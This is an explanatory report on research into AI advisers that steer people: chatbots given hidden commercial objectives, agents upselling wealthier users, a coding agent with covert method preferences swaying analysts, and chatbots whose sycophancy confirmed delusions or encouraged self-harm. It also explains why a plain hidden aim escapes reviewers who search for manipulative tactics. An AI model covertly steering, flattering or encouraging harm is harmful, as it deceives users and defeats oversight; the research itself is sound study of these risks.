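#### Why it matters that the tactics added nothing

Adding a list of tactics to the adviser's hidden objective produced no clear gain. If the objective alone is enough, a shop can get most of the effect by telling its chatbot which product to promote. That is an ordinary commercial instruction, and nothing in it would alert a reviewer who was looking for manipulation. If harmful steering required psychological tactics, defenders could search an adviser's instructions for those tactics or its replies for guilt trips, and they could expect few operators to have the skill.

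However, besides its aim, the steering adviser without the list of tactics had the participant's personality profile and instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The experiment shows that GPT-4o did not need a list of tactics to steer people, but it may still have used tactics.

The groups were also small. The figures for products imply that each steering group had 38 people, who made 114 decisions, so a true difference of ten points in either direction would fit the data. The tactics may also have made people more suspicious, since 11 of 38 mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the adviser had the list, compared with 5 of 38 when it didn't. Nobody had asked them about motives, so others may have been suspicious without saying so.

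### Two funds that track the same index

Someone could dispute the rankings that Sabour and colleagues built into their scenarios, because whether a subscription is worse than a higher price depends partly on the buyer. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoids this problem by offering people two funds, one of which always pays more. The experiment is very close to the situation of the client in this report.

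Each investor received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods and decided how many to put into an index fund every time. Only then did the investor see two providers, whose funds tracked the same invented index:

- Provider A took a commission of 2 units from every contribution and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B took a commission of 6 units from every contribution and 3% of the final value.

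If *x* is the contribution per period, β the commission and α the percentage fee, the investor finally receives:

payout = (*x* − β) × (1 − α) × *G*

*G* stands for the growth of the index over the six periods. It is the same for both providers, so it can't affect which of them is better. An investor only needs to compare the rest of the formula:

- contribution of 50, provider A: (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68
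- contribution of 50, provider B: (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68
- contribution of 100, provider A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18
- contribution of 100, provider B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

Whether the index rises or falls, A is better for someone who contributes 50 units and B is better for someone who contributes 100. The two are equal at about 66.7 units. A quick way to compare them is to express the commission as a percentage of the contribution and add the other fee. At 50 units, A costs 4% + 9% = 13% and B costs 12% + 3% = 15%. The calculation is easy once someone has thought of it, but more than a third of the people without advice chose the worse fund.

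The adviser was GPT-5 mini, which had the contribution and all the fees. The researchers told it to promote a randomly chosen provider but gave it no arguments or tactics. When they had asked it neutrally which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice was rarely the result of misjudging the options.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
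|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot, no interest mentioned** | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| **Chatbot from the investor's bank, interest disclosed** | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| **Another participant, paid for success** | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot raised this share by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. That cut is a 46% drop, so the bad advice steered nearly half of the investors who would have chosen the better fund on their own away from it. The odds of choosing the worse fund rose about 3.3-fold, from 0.57 to 1.91, which is a smaller increase than in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. But this adviser had no personality profile, and investors could end the conversation after one message.

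This is better evidence that a plain aim is enough. The sample was much larger, with about 300 investors for each combination of adviser and promoted fund. The instructions contained little beyond the aim, and the investors could see the fees.

People may do even worse when the adviser also controls the evidence. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an experiment on a system that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers planted misleading documents and told the system to reframe what it found. On decisions with a known right answer, accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points when people made the decisions and by up to 28 points when AI agents did.

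#### Disclosing the bank's interest

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of a chatbot that came from their bank. In this version, another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund, and investors knew this. The disclosure made no clear difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% without the disclosure. The 95% interval for the difference is about −7 to 9 points, so the disclosure may have helped slightly but can't have removed much of a 29-point effect.

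The investors had a reason to be suspicious, though they did not know which choice would pay the bank, so they could not tell whether to lean toward A or B. A notice such as "we earn a commission if you choose B" might work better, because they would know which recommendation to discount. In the experiment on economic policy described earlier, the warning that weakened ChatGPT's influence was specific in this way, describing the chatbot as biased against the reader's own party. However, Greubel and colleagues cite work by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which chatbots increased the sales of sponsored products and an explicit sponsorship label did not significantly reduce the effect.

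In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Fabian Herweg concludes that transparency about the use of AI isn't enough and that providers should be required to align the advice with customers' interests and have it audited. The experiment supports the first claim only for the vague kind of disclosure it tested, and it didn't test audits.

#### The human advisers

The human advisers, who could also earn £2.50, influenced investors less than the bank's chatbot did. The gap was 9.9 points when they promoted the better fund and 13.6 points when they promoted the worse one. Most of these advisers were ordinary online workers. In a smaller test, 200 investors talked to people who listed their job as financial adviser, and the gap was smaller but still present.

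Nobody knows exactly why the chatbot did better. It exchanged about as many messages as the human advisers, used similar arguments about fees and made a clear recommendation about as often, though its messages were longer. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score every conversation for persuasiveness. The chatbot's conversations scored higher, and the scores accounted for a considerable part of its lead. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's messages, and a model may give higher scores to its own style. The researchers also ran the versions of the experiment on different days, so the groups were not perfectly comparable, but adjusting for the differences they could measure hardly changed the results.

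### Frequent tactics and successful ones

The largest experiment of this kind came from Google DeepMind in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Participants gave their position, from 0 to 100, on a question of public policy, investment or health. They then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or read one-sided information cards as a control.

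Gemini had a covert goal in both AI groups. With explicit steering, it was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. With non-explicit steering, it was given only the goal and instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Comparing the two groups tests the same idea as the list of tactics in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, but with far more people.

Afterwards, participants had to back their final position with actions:

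- In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group.
- In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real-looking $1 bonus on their own allocation.
- In the health task, they chose between two food supplements. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial pack.

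Participants believed that their money was at stake when they made their choices. They learned at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moved further toward a side they already favoured** | Both AI groups more than the cards | Both AI groups more than the cards, explicit steering most | Non-explicit steering less than the cards |
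| **Changed sides** | Both AI groups more than the cards | Both AI groups more than the cards | Explicit steering more than the other two |
| **Signed a petition or asked for a consultation** | Both AI groups more than the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| **Gave or staked money** | No clear difference | Both AI groups more than the cards | No clear difference |

The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health. The health result may have more to do with the cards than with the model. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, and these cards were unusually effective, leaving the model less room to do better. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its built-in safeguards made it more cautious there.

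None of the three tasks has a right answer. A young saver might well be better off in the risky fund, so the finance results show that people changed their choices but not that the change harmed them. The experiment by Greubel and colleagues is smaller but gives better evidence of harm.

#### Efficacy and propensity

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model search Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning other people. They did this only for the policy conversations, where they had validated the method. At least one of the tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering.

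The model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but it was not detectably more successful on any of the four policy outcomes. Explicit steering had an advantage on one outcome in finance and one in health. Nobody counted the tactics in those two areas, so it isn't clear whether they made the difference.

People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the model's position, while those who read attacks on other people or doubts about their own surroundings were more likely to. A model may turn to guilt trips only when someone is already resisting, so we can't conclude from this correlation that they backfire. The researchers also didn't correct the correlations for the number of tactics they examined. Appeals to fear and guilt were nonetheless among Gemini's most frequent tactics. In the experiment by Sabour and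 colleagues, where GPT-4o could pick tactics from a list, it relied most on making people feel good and used guilt trips in only 2.4% of its replies about products.

Training a model to avoid the eight tactics would presumably reduce its propensity to manipulate, which is worthwhile if people have a right not to be manipulated even when the attempt fails. But these results give little reason to expect the model to become much less able to move people toward a hidden goal. In conversations about politics, much of a model's persuasive effect seems to come from the claims it supplies, and a model can supply true, well-chosen claims in favour of one fund without using any of the eight tactics.

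#### Differences between countries

All the outcomes differed between countries. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results were often indistinguishable. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them had strengthened their opinions.

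Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one country may not predict results in another, which seems right. But their comparison doesn't show that Indians are easier for an AI system to influence. It pools the groups and measures how often people in each country signed or paid, and people in one country may be more willing to sign petitions even without a chatbot. The policies and other materials also differed between countries. A comparison of susceptibility would need to use the gap between the AI groups and the card group in each country.

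### A few pence and a short acquaintance

In all three experiments, bad choices cost people very little. The scenarios of Sabour and colleagues were hypothetical, and the fund experiment involved real money but not much of it. Its index grew by an average of 18% per period, so a contribution of 1 unit in each of the six periods grew to about 11.1 units on average. An investor lost the following amounts by choosing the worse fund, at 400 units to the pound:

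- contribution of 50: 1.00 × 11.1 ≈ 11 units, or about 3 pence
- contribution of 100: 2.00 × 11.1 ≈ 22 units, or about 6 pence

The human advisers, by contrast, could gain £2.50. Investors didn't know the exact loss, but the whole task was worth only a few pounds to them, and they may have followed the advice to save effort. Someone with a pension at stake might spend an hour checking, but they might not, because small annual fees look just as harmless in real life and few people work out what they cost over thirty years. The film experiments suggest that higher stakes make people somewhat more careful, but the stakes there were also tiny.

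Participants also couldn't check the advice as easily as they could have at home. Akbulut and colleagues didn't let them leave the browser window, since a search would have revealed that the charities were invented. The client could look up the fee, ask a friend or ask a second chatbot the same question. If something prompts her to check, she is therefore probably more likely to avoid a bad recommendation than these figures suggest.

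On the other hand, the experiments may understate the risk because participants consulted their adviser on three decisions at most, while the client may have used hers for months. In the emotional scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, people became somewhat more likely to switch to a worse option over successive decisions, though that trend could be due to chance. Longer use would also give the client more chances to notice that the adviser was misleading her, but only if she learns how her choices turned out. Participants in that study didn't learn which options were best until it was over.

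The participants were mostly members of the public, but early results from two experiments don't support the idea that professionals resist better. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an experiment at Anthropic with 50 data analysts, and *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), reports one with 225 physicians.

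### Steering that nobody ordered

In each of these experiments, a researcher wrote the hidden objective. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), an audit led by Aman Priyanshu of Cisco Foundation AI with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether AI models steer users without being given such an objective. The team asked 13 models to choose health insurance, flights and graduate programmes for fictional users. The models could read personal information about each user but were not told to favour expensive options. Across 325,000 runs, the team varied the user's wealth and kept the request the same.

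Eight of the 13 models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users, according to Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*. The largest gaps in average price were $198 for a flight, $284 a month for insurance and nearly $3,900 a year for a degree. Sometimes a model inferred from a single email that the user was well off. The most troubling result is that the pattern also appeared when users had asked for a cheaper option, since a user's wealth has no bearing on that request.

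The researchers call this "adversarial delegation", a term that suggests a conflict of interest, although nobody in the experiment had an interest in selling expensive flights. By the definitions used here, an expensive flight for someone who asked for a cheap one is an honest error, though a strange one because it consistently goes in the same direction. A seller would benefit from such an error and might be slow to correct it. The most likely source is the training data, in which rich people presumably buy expensive things, but the audit doesn't establish the cause. Five of the 13 models did not show the pattern, so giving a model personal information doesn't always produce it.

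When the researchers withheld details of employment and demographics, the gap remained and sometimes grew. Withholding the financial data largely closed it, but other data, such as an inbox full of hotel bookings, can reveal wealth just as well. The researchers therefore recommend rules on what an assistant may use the information for, as well as limits on what it may see.

Because the audit had no human participants, it can't show what people would have done with the recommendations. In the fund experiment, about a third of investors chose the better fund even when the chatbot promoted the worse one, so some real travellers would presumably have noticed the price and refused. They would not have that chance if the agent had permission to book the ticket itself. The audit also didn't measure harm, so it can't show how many users were worse off. A wealthy traveller who has not mentioned price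 may prefer a direct flight at $198 more, and a good human travel agent might suggest the same one. The audit used 32 invented profiles and mock lists of products from a single US location. Real users' inboxes are messier, which could make wealth harder or easier to infer.

When an operator does tell a model to steer users, their apparent wealth also seems to affect what it recommends. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* describes a test in which the instructions encouraged 23 models to favour sponsored airlines. Eighteen of them usually recommended a sponsored flight for $1,200 or more over one for less than $700. The models recommended the sponsored flight to users who seemed to have high incomes 64.1% of the time, and to others 48.6% of the time. The post's objections are that the more expensive flight may be better on a route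 such as New York to Mumbai, and that the models were only doing what they were told. The models were following instructions, but that doesn't help a traveller who sees only the recommendation.

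## Influence on professionals doing their own work

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public making decisions outside their own work. The client's broker could argue that its analysts would have done better, since they know how to question a recommendation and have to answer for the result. Many organisations assume something similar when they let an AI agent do the work and have a qualified person sign it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence.

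### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

To test this, Herdagdelen and colleagues recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out causes from data. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, evaluating a paid advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity and then recommend expanding or ending it.

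The analysts faced four choices of method, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the options, and OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

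| Choice | One option | The other option | Chose the favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure of productivity** | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| **Weighting** | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| **Comparison** | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | Changes over time in the two groups (difference-in-differences) | 82% |
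| **Farms covered** | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme | 81% |

These choices look technical, but they can decide the recommendation. The cooperative wanted a gain in productivity of at least 3–4%. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has 80 small farms and 20 large ones, that the large ones grow 80% of the crop, and that the programme raises productivity by 6% on small farms and 1% on large ones:

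- every farm counts equally: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%
- farms count by production: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%

The first analyst recommends expanding the programme and the second recommends ending it, and neither has made a mistake.

### What the 86% means

Averaged over the four choices, analysts took the favoured option 86% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip agrees with half of all choices by chance. Suppose that analysts simply follow the agent in a share *q* of decisions and choose independently in the rest:

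*q* + (1 − *q*) / 2 = 0.86, so *q* = 0.72

The experiment gives the same figure directly. Analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points.

The agent changed the outcome in roughly 36 of every 100 decisions rather than 72, because in about half of those 72 the coin would have landed on the option the analyst would have chosen anyway. This estimate assumes that the analysts would have reached a view of their own, and many may not have had one yet. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

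Some analysts chose an option before the agent gave its view. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60% of cases when the agent then argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% is the rate of switching without opposition, so the agent caused almost all of the switching when it disagreed.

The 60% is a rough estimate. If the agent spoke first in 77% of the 200 decisions, the analyst spoke first in at most 46, and the agent would have disagreed in about half of those. With about two dozen cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 80%.

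### A weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference on the final question. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the programme. This difference is much smaller than for the choices of method and may be due to chance.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 for the effect on the recommendation in a simple comparison and 0.069 in the main model, which adjusts for some participant characteristics. Both come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, and then neither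 would be significant. The main model deserves more weight because the researchers specified it in their registered plan, although they registered that plan only after the first 17 analysts had started.

By the time the analysts reached the recommendation, they had a number to compare with a threshold, which probably left less room for argument. But the number depended on the four earlier choices, which the agent had influenced.

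In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations from the four earlier coin flips alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. If the result holds up, the agent had a large influence on the recommendation without arguing for it. The result needs to be tested on a second sample, because four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes and 50 analysts provide only about three people for each.

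Reviewers who check such work for mistakes, or for whether the recommendation follows from the estimate, will find nothing wrong, because the influence is in choices that the final document may mention in a single line.

### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

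Those two figures can be explained without assuming concealment or self-deception, because people who have to justify a statistical method normally give the reasons for it, not where they learned them. An analyst who had taken the same argument from a textbook might not have mentioned the textbook.

Of the analysts who answered the final questionnaire, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as the others. Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. A manager therefore can't find out how much an agent influenced a piece of work by asking the person who signed it.

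Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that only six of the analysts guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, and none guessed that a coin flip had set the agent's preferences.

### Would an ordinary agent have this much influence?

The experiment probably overstates the influence an agent would have in everyday use. The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An agent without such instructions might have listed both options and left the choice open.

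The analysts also had little basis for disagreeing. They knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agricultural economist might have had a firm opinion on whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost. The task used synthetic data, so a poor recommendation would not have harmed a real farm.

Eleven other analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used the agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. These figures can't show how much the agent contributed, because the 11 had less experience on average and had chosen how to work. A better comparison would randomly give some analysts an agent with no assigned preference.

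Agents have preferences even when nobody assigns them any. When researchers ran an agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares the methods of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with those of human researchers who had worked on the same question in an earlier project. The two agents resembled each other more than either resembled the humans. For example, both narrowed the sample of countries, while the humans spread their choices more evenly across the available samples. The agents still differed on some points. Claude Code entered two related measures into its main model together, which none of the human researchers had done, and Codex kept them separate.

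A model's preferences matter most when many people rely on it. Suppose ten research teams all face one of these choices. If they choose independently and both options are equally attractive, all ten will agree about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰). If they all use an agent with the same preference and follow it as often as the analysts did, all ten will pick the favoured option about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). A reader would take such agreement as strong evidence for the method, though it may only be the result of using the same product. The 22% is probably too high for an ordinary agent, for the reasons above, but even a much weaker preference would make agreement weaker evidence.

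### Lost independence or a good argument

The most worrying interpretation is that the analysts stopped using their own judgment. They had the training to compare the options but often didn't ask what the alternatives were. TecnoAndroid suggests a more favourable interpretation, that an analyst who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument has not necessarily given up any independence. Both options were defensible, the agent's arguments were honest, and accepting a good suggestion from a colleague is a normal part of professional work.

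The usual test of overreliance can't settle this, because neither option was wrong.

The favourable interpretation may well be fair to the individual analysts, but their choice of method still depended largely on a coin flip. Because the agent succeeded with either option, the analysts can't have been picking the one with the better arguments overall, and instead accepted the arguments they happened to hear.

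Several further experiments could separate the two interpretations:

- The agent could give a poor argument for its option, or none. Analysts who weigh arguments should then follow it less often, and analysts who simply defer should follow it about as often as before.
- The agent could present the best case for both options before stating its preference. If analysts still mostly chose the favoured one, the arguments would not be the main reason.
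- The researchers could ask the analysts afterwards for the best case against their own choice. Someone who had weighed the options should be able to give one.
- A human colleague could make the same arguments. If analysts followed the colleague just as often, the effect would have little to do with AI.

The experiment is also hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. The agent gave honest reasons, which is persuasion. But the analysts presumably assumed that it had formed its preference by considering the problem, and the researchers kept them from learning otherwise. This was mildly deceptive, like the fund adviser's silence about its commission. An agent that merely has a built-in preference for one method deceives nobody, although the analyst may make the same choice.

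### Recommendations with and without reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux et al., 2025) describes a field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for solutions to social problems, and asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 entries on global health. One group worked alone, a second saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from an AI system, and a third saw a recommendation with a written explanation.

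Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI assistance were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the system's recommendation than those who worked alone. The effect was strongest when the system recommended rejection. Mistaken rejections are harder to catch than mistaken acceptances, because organisers rarely look again at entries that failed.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, evaluators followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with explanations, on subjective criteria that depended on the evaluator's judgment. Explanations made no clear difference on objective criteria, such as whether an entry met the formal requirements.

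The explanations therefore had an effect of their own, which counts against the idea that evaluators simply deferred to the machine. Judged against later in-depth assessments by experts, the decisions of both groups with AI were better than those of the group without it, but the explanations brought no further improvement. Evaluators seem to have found the reasons convincing without becoming better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Marusich and colleagues found much the same with members of the public.

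The 228 evaluators were 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community, and the 2024 version reports similar effects in both groups. Because both groups saw the same recommendations on the same entries, this is the most direct evidence here on whether expertise makes people less susceptible to influence. But the 72 experts were spread over three conditions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

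Evaluators who engaged more closely with the AI system's text on subjective criteria, as measured by their mouse movements, overruled the system more often. Closer reading may have revealed weaknesses in the explanations. Evaluators who already disagreed may also have read more closely to find out why.

### Doctors who receive a wrong diagnosis

In medicine, researchers can test professionals in their own field on cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations, while for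 the other half the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the set with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.3 to 20.7. Both groups saw sound advice on the other three cases, so the loss on the flawed ones was probably about twice as large, or 28 points.

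This is clear evidence that trained professionals can follow wrong advice in their own subject, even after a course on avoiding that mistake. It doesn't show that they would have done better without any AI system, because both groups had one. The harm caused by the errors may explain only part of the difference between the groups, and the rest may be help that the second group didn't get. A third group working without recommendations would have separated these effects. The physicians also worked from written cases and couldn't examine a patient or consult a colleague.

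Knowledge can still help people spot bad advice. In the study by Fan and colleagues, participants who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers much more than wrong ones, and a doctor who has seen a disease many times will presumably notice when an AI system gets it wrong. But this protects people only on questions whose answers they already know. A professional's field is much wider than that, and people tend to consult an adviser about the parts of it where they are least sure.

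## What records of real use show

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the topics and the AI system's goal. In real use, people choose what to ask, and usually nobody has told the system to steer them. Records of real use show what people ask and how chatbots answer, but they have no control group and rarely include a correct answer to compare with the chatbot's.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

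Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't the person's own, and actions that don't fit the person's values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could press them to rank economic needs above nature when that isn't their view. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they send because they are short of time.

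A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. They compare this with a doctor who both controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the illness, and so could mislead the patient, whether or not the doctor does.

The classification had three steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
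2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. In moderate and severe cases it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user's regret.
3. Opus wrote short descriptions of what happened, and software grouped similar ones. The researchers read summaries of the groups, which protected users' privacy.

For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counts as severe. For actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" is a mild case, and one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life is a severe one. Anthropic's own summary of the research gives these approximate rates:

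| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs** | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Distorted value judgments** | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Distorted actions** | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs of actual harm were rarer. Out of 1.5 million conversations, Opus found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 (0.048%) and of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018%). Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and later said that the message "wasn't me".

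Conversations on personal subjects most often had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary) and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. For software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%.

In these conversations, Claude rarely talked anyone out of an opinion. It most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing too readily. Users voiced a suspicion, for example that relatives and colleagues were watching them, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users built further claims on the reply. When value judgments were involved, users asked "am I wrong?" and Claude called a partner toxic or manipulative. Most of the experiments measured how far an AI system can move people away from their initial view, so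 they would miss cases where it makes them more certain of that view.

### What a classifier can't know

These figures would probably miss the client with the two funds. Her adviser's three calm paragraphs contradicted nothing she believed, and a classifier that reads only the transcript has no fee schedule to check them against, so it would most likely rate the conversation "none". Sharma and colleagues found that outright fabrication was uncommon, but that may be partly because plausible fabrications are hard to spot. Their rates are therefore a poor guide to how often honest errors occur.

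The classifier also has no data on what users did after the conversation. A user who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it, so the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. But a user who says "I'll send this" may change their mind.

Small classification errors can greatly change the rates of severe cases. Opus's ratings on the four-level scale were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts a severe case rated moderate as agreement. The reported rate implies about 760 severe cases of potentially distorted beliefs per million conversations. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 500 of those 760 would be false alarms. The first step also lost a little over 10% of the moderate and severe cases, which would lower the reported rates. Sharma and colleagues warn against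 treating the rates as precise.

A rate per conversation also says little about how many people are affected. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each user has 500 conversations a year, so that the average user has 500 / 1,300 ≈ 0.38 severe ones:

- if severe conversations strike users at random, about 32% of users have at least one in a year
- if each affected user has 100 of them, about 0.4% of users are affected

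The study examined each conversation on its own, so it can't show whether the problem is widespread but occasional or serious for a small group.

### Users rate these conversations highly

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, which sends the text to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifier on more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.

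Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, but above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. That makes sense, because people who adopt a false belief think they have learned something and, unlike someone who regrets sending a message, don't know that anything went wrong. In the shopping experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most people also said the adviser steering them was helpful.

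High ratings matter because developers use human preferences in training. To see what such training might encourage, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times. They then used a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, to select the best answer to each prompt. This model had also been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness. The answers it selected were about as likely to encourage deference as answers chosen at random, so training with this model would probably neither create the problem nor remove it.

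Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but was spread over several months, which suggests that the new models don't fully explain it. Conversations about personal subjects became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects.

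The rise could occur without any change in how Claude behaves. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 30 harmful ones and 400 complaints about failed tasks. If better models halve the complaints and the number of harmful conversations stays the same, the total falls to 800 and the harmful share rises from 3% to 3.75%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that Claude has become worse for people.

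### Nineteen people who came to harm

The summaries from Claude's data describe groups of conversations and quote only short phrases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the full text of 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o. Some participants joined the study through a support group for people harmed by AI, and others through journalists or public announcements.

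The researchers defined 28 features, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a Gemini model mark them in every message. In a check of 560 messages, its labels matched the human majority's 77.9% of the time. The model marked claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages, and in 37.5% the chatbot described the user or their ideas as hugely significant. The paper gives two figures for the share of the chatbots' messages that contained some kind of sycophancy, one above 70% and the other above 80%.

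About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become affectionate.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide. After messages about violence toward others, the chatbots encouraged the user in a third of cases, according to the paper's chart. One passage gives 17%, possibly confusing this figure with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence.

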